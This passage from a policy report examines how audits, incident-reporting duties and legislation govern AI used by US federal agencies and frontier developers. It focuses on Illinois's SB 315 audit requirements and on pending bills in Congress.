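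The duty is weak because each agency enforces it against itself. FedScoop reported no case of OMB ordering an agency to shut down a system after the April deadline. OMB could strengthen the duty by requiring an agency to suspend a system within a fixed period after the agency's inspector general reports a violation, unless OMB publishes a reason to keep using it. Someone outside the office that runs the system would also have to settle disputes about its label.

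Inspectors can report a problem before an audit ends, as VA's did in a short memorandum on clinical chat tools, but the agency does not have to act on the warning. If VA had classed the tools as high-impact, the same memorandum could have identified a breach of M-25-21 and triggered the duty to stop using them.

**Mandatory incident reports.** Auditors often learn of a failure late because nobody has to tell them. New state laws require private companies that develop the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents. Illinois and New York give them 72 hours and California gives them 15 days, but all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

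A similar rule for agencies would need a much lower threshold. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk covers an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, one at a time, and would not have met that definition. A rule for benefits systems could require a report when reviewers overturn an unusually high share of decisions in a month. Under such a rule, Michigan's appeals would have triggered a report well before its auditor raised the problem.

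An agency can leave a recommendation open for years with little consequence. Congress could change that by withholding money for a high-impact system until an inspector general confirms that the agency has completed its tests.

This arrangement could create a long queue, because inspectors general have lost so many staff. It could also compromise their independence, because an inspector general who approved a launch would have to judge that decision if the system later failed. The problem would be smaller, but would remain, if inspectors general only confirmed that an independent tester had done the work and did not endorse the system.

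A law could require regular audits of high-impact AI, so that the audits would not depend on a complaint or a request from Congress. Illinois has written such a requirement for private developers.

### Illinois's audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 7, 2026. The law applies to companies that train "frontier" models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, these large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The law is the first in the United States to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

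The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with its own safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. An auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements.

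The audits therefore check against a fixed list of subjects, but mainly against limits that the developer sets for itself. Suppose two companies test whether their models can help someone build a biological weapon. One company's framework requires extra safeguards if a model passes 20 percent of the tests, and the other's requires them only at 80 percent. A model that passes half the tests would get extra safeguards at the first company but not at the second, and both companies could still pass the audit. The auditor could report that a company had broken its own rule, but the act sets no limit on how high a score the company can allow before it must add safeguards.

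The Defense Department's AI tenets had the same weakness. Like the department, an Illinois developer can rewrite its own framework, though it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The developer is more constrained than a federal agency with voluntary guidelines, because it breaks the law if it doesn't follow its framework.

The act lets auditors see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may restrict their note-taking and forbid them to copy or remove anything. It can also redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and the state's attorney general receives the redacted version.

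The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting factories did in Gujarat before its reforms. The act prohibits either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result, but its audit provisions don't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient firm the following year. Illinois requires none of the Gujarat reforms, such as assigning auditors at random. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified firms, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience.

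Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those maximums are 0.2 percent and 0.6 percent of a year's sales. The act still allows stronger enforcement than GAO has, because GAO cannot penalize an agency.

The act also has upfront requirements. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement with the state. It must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. Illinois has thus added audits to its pre-launch rules rather than replacing them.

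A federal version for government AI could avoid some of these weaknesses. Inspectors general could audit each agency's high-impact systems every year against M-25-21, so agencies would not choose their own auditors. The memorandum also requires agencies to test their systems before launch but, like the Illinois act, mostly lets them decide how accurate a system must be. To give auditors a firm standard, OMB or Congress would have to require agencies to set error limits in advance and have someone independent approve them.

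### Bills in Congress

One bill would give auditors the binding criteria they often lack. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, which U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, Zach Nunn and Don Beyer introduced on May 14, would require federal agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is now voluntary. Agencies would also have to develop AI standards and work with NIST to make them consistent, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*.

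Auditors could then cite a law when an agency ignored the framework, and OMB could not withdraw the requirement by issuing a new memorandum. The framework describes how to manage risk but sets no maximum error rates, so auditors would still have trouble showing that a particular system was too inaccurate. The bill was referred to the House science committee.

A broader bill from Lieu and Representative Jay Obernolte, the American Leadership in AI Act, includes provisions to modernize how the government adopts AI and manages its risks. It could also put into law duties that now depend on OMB, if the final text includes them. Several committees would have to approve it, and PYMNTS (2026) describes it as something of a placeholder until the next Congress meets in January.

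Another bipartisan proposal would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). If the board could open an investigation as soon as a serious failure occurred, it would reduce the wait for a congressional committee to request an audit, but it would still begin work only after the failure. Lawmakers have also proposed safeguards for federal use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. These safeguards could matter more than a later audit because an agent can take many harmful actions before anyone reviews them.

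According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports from developers of advanced models. This could give agencies better information about the models they buy, but auditors would still need to examine how agencies used them.

An earlier proposal came closer to a full set of upfront requirements for agencies. AGORA's *PREPARED for AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, describes a bill that would have made agencies classify AI by risk, evaluate and monitor it, and update their purchasing rules. It would also have banned some uses, including emotion detection. The bill lapsed. The current bills will also lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027, although their sponsors could reintroduce them.
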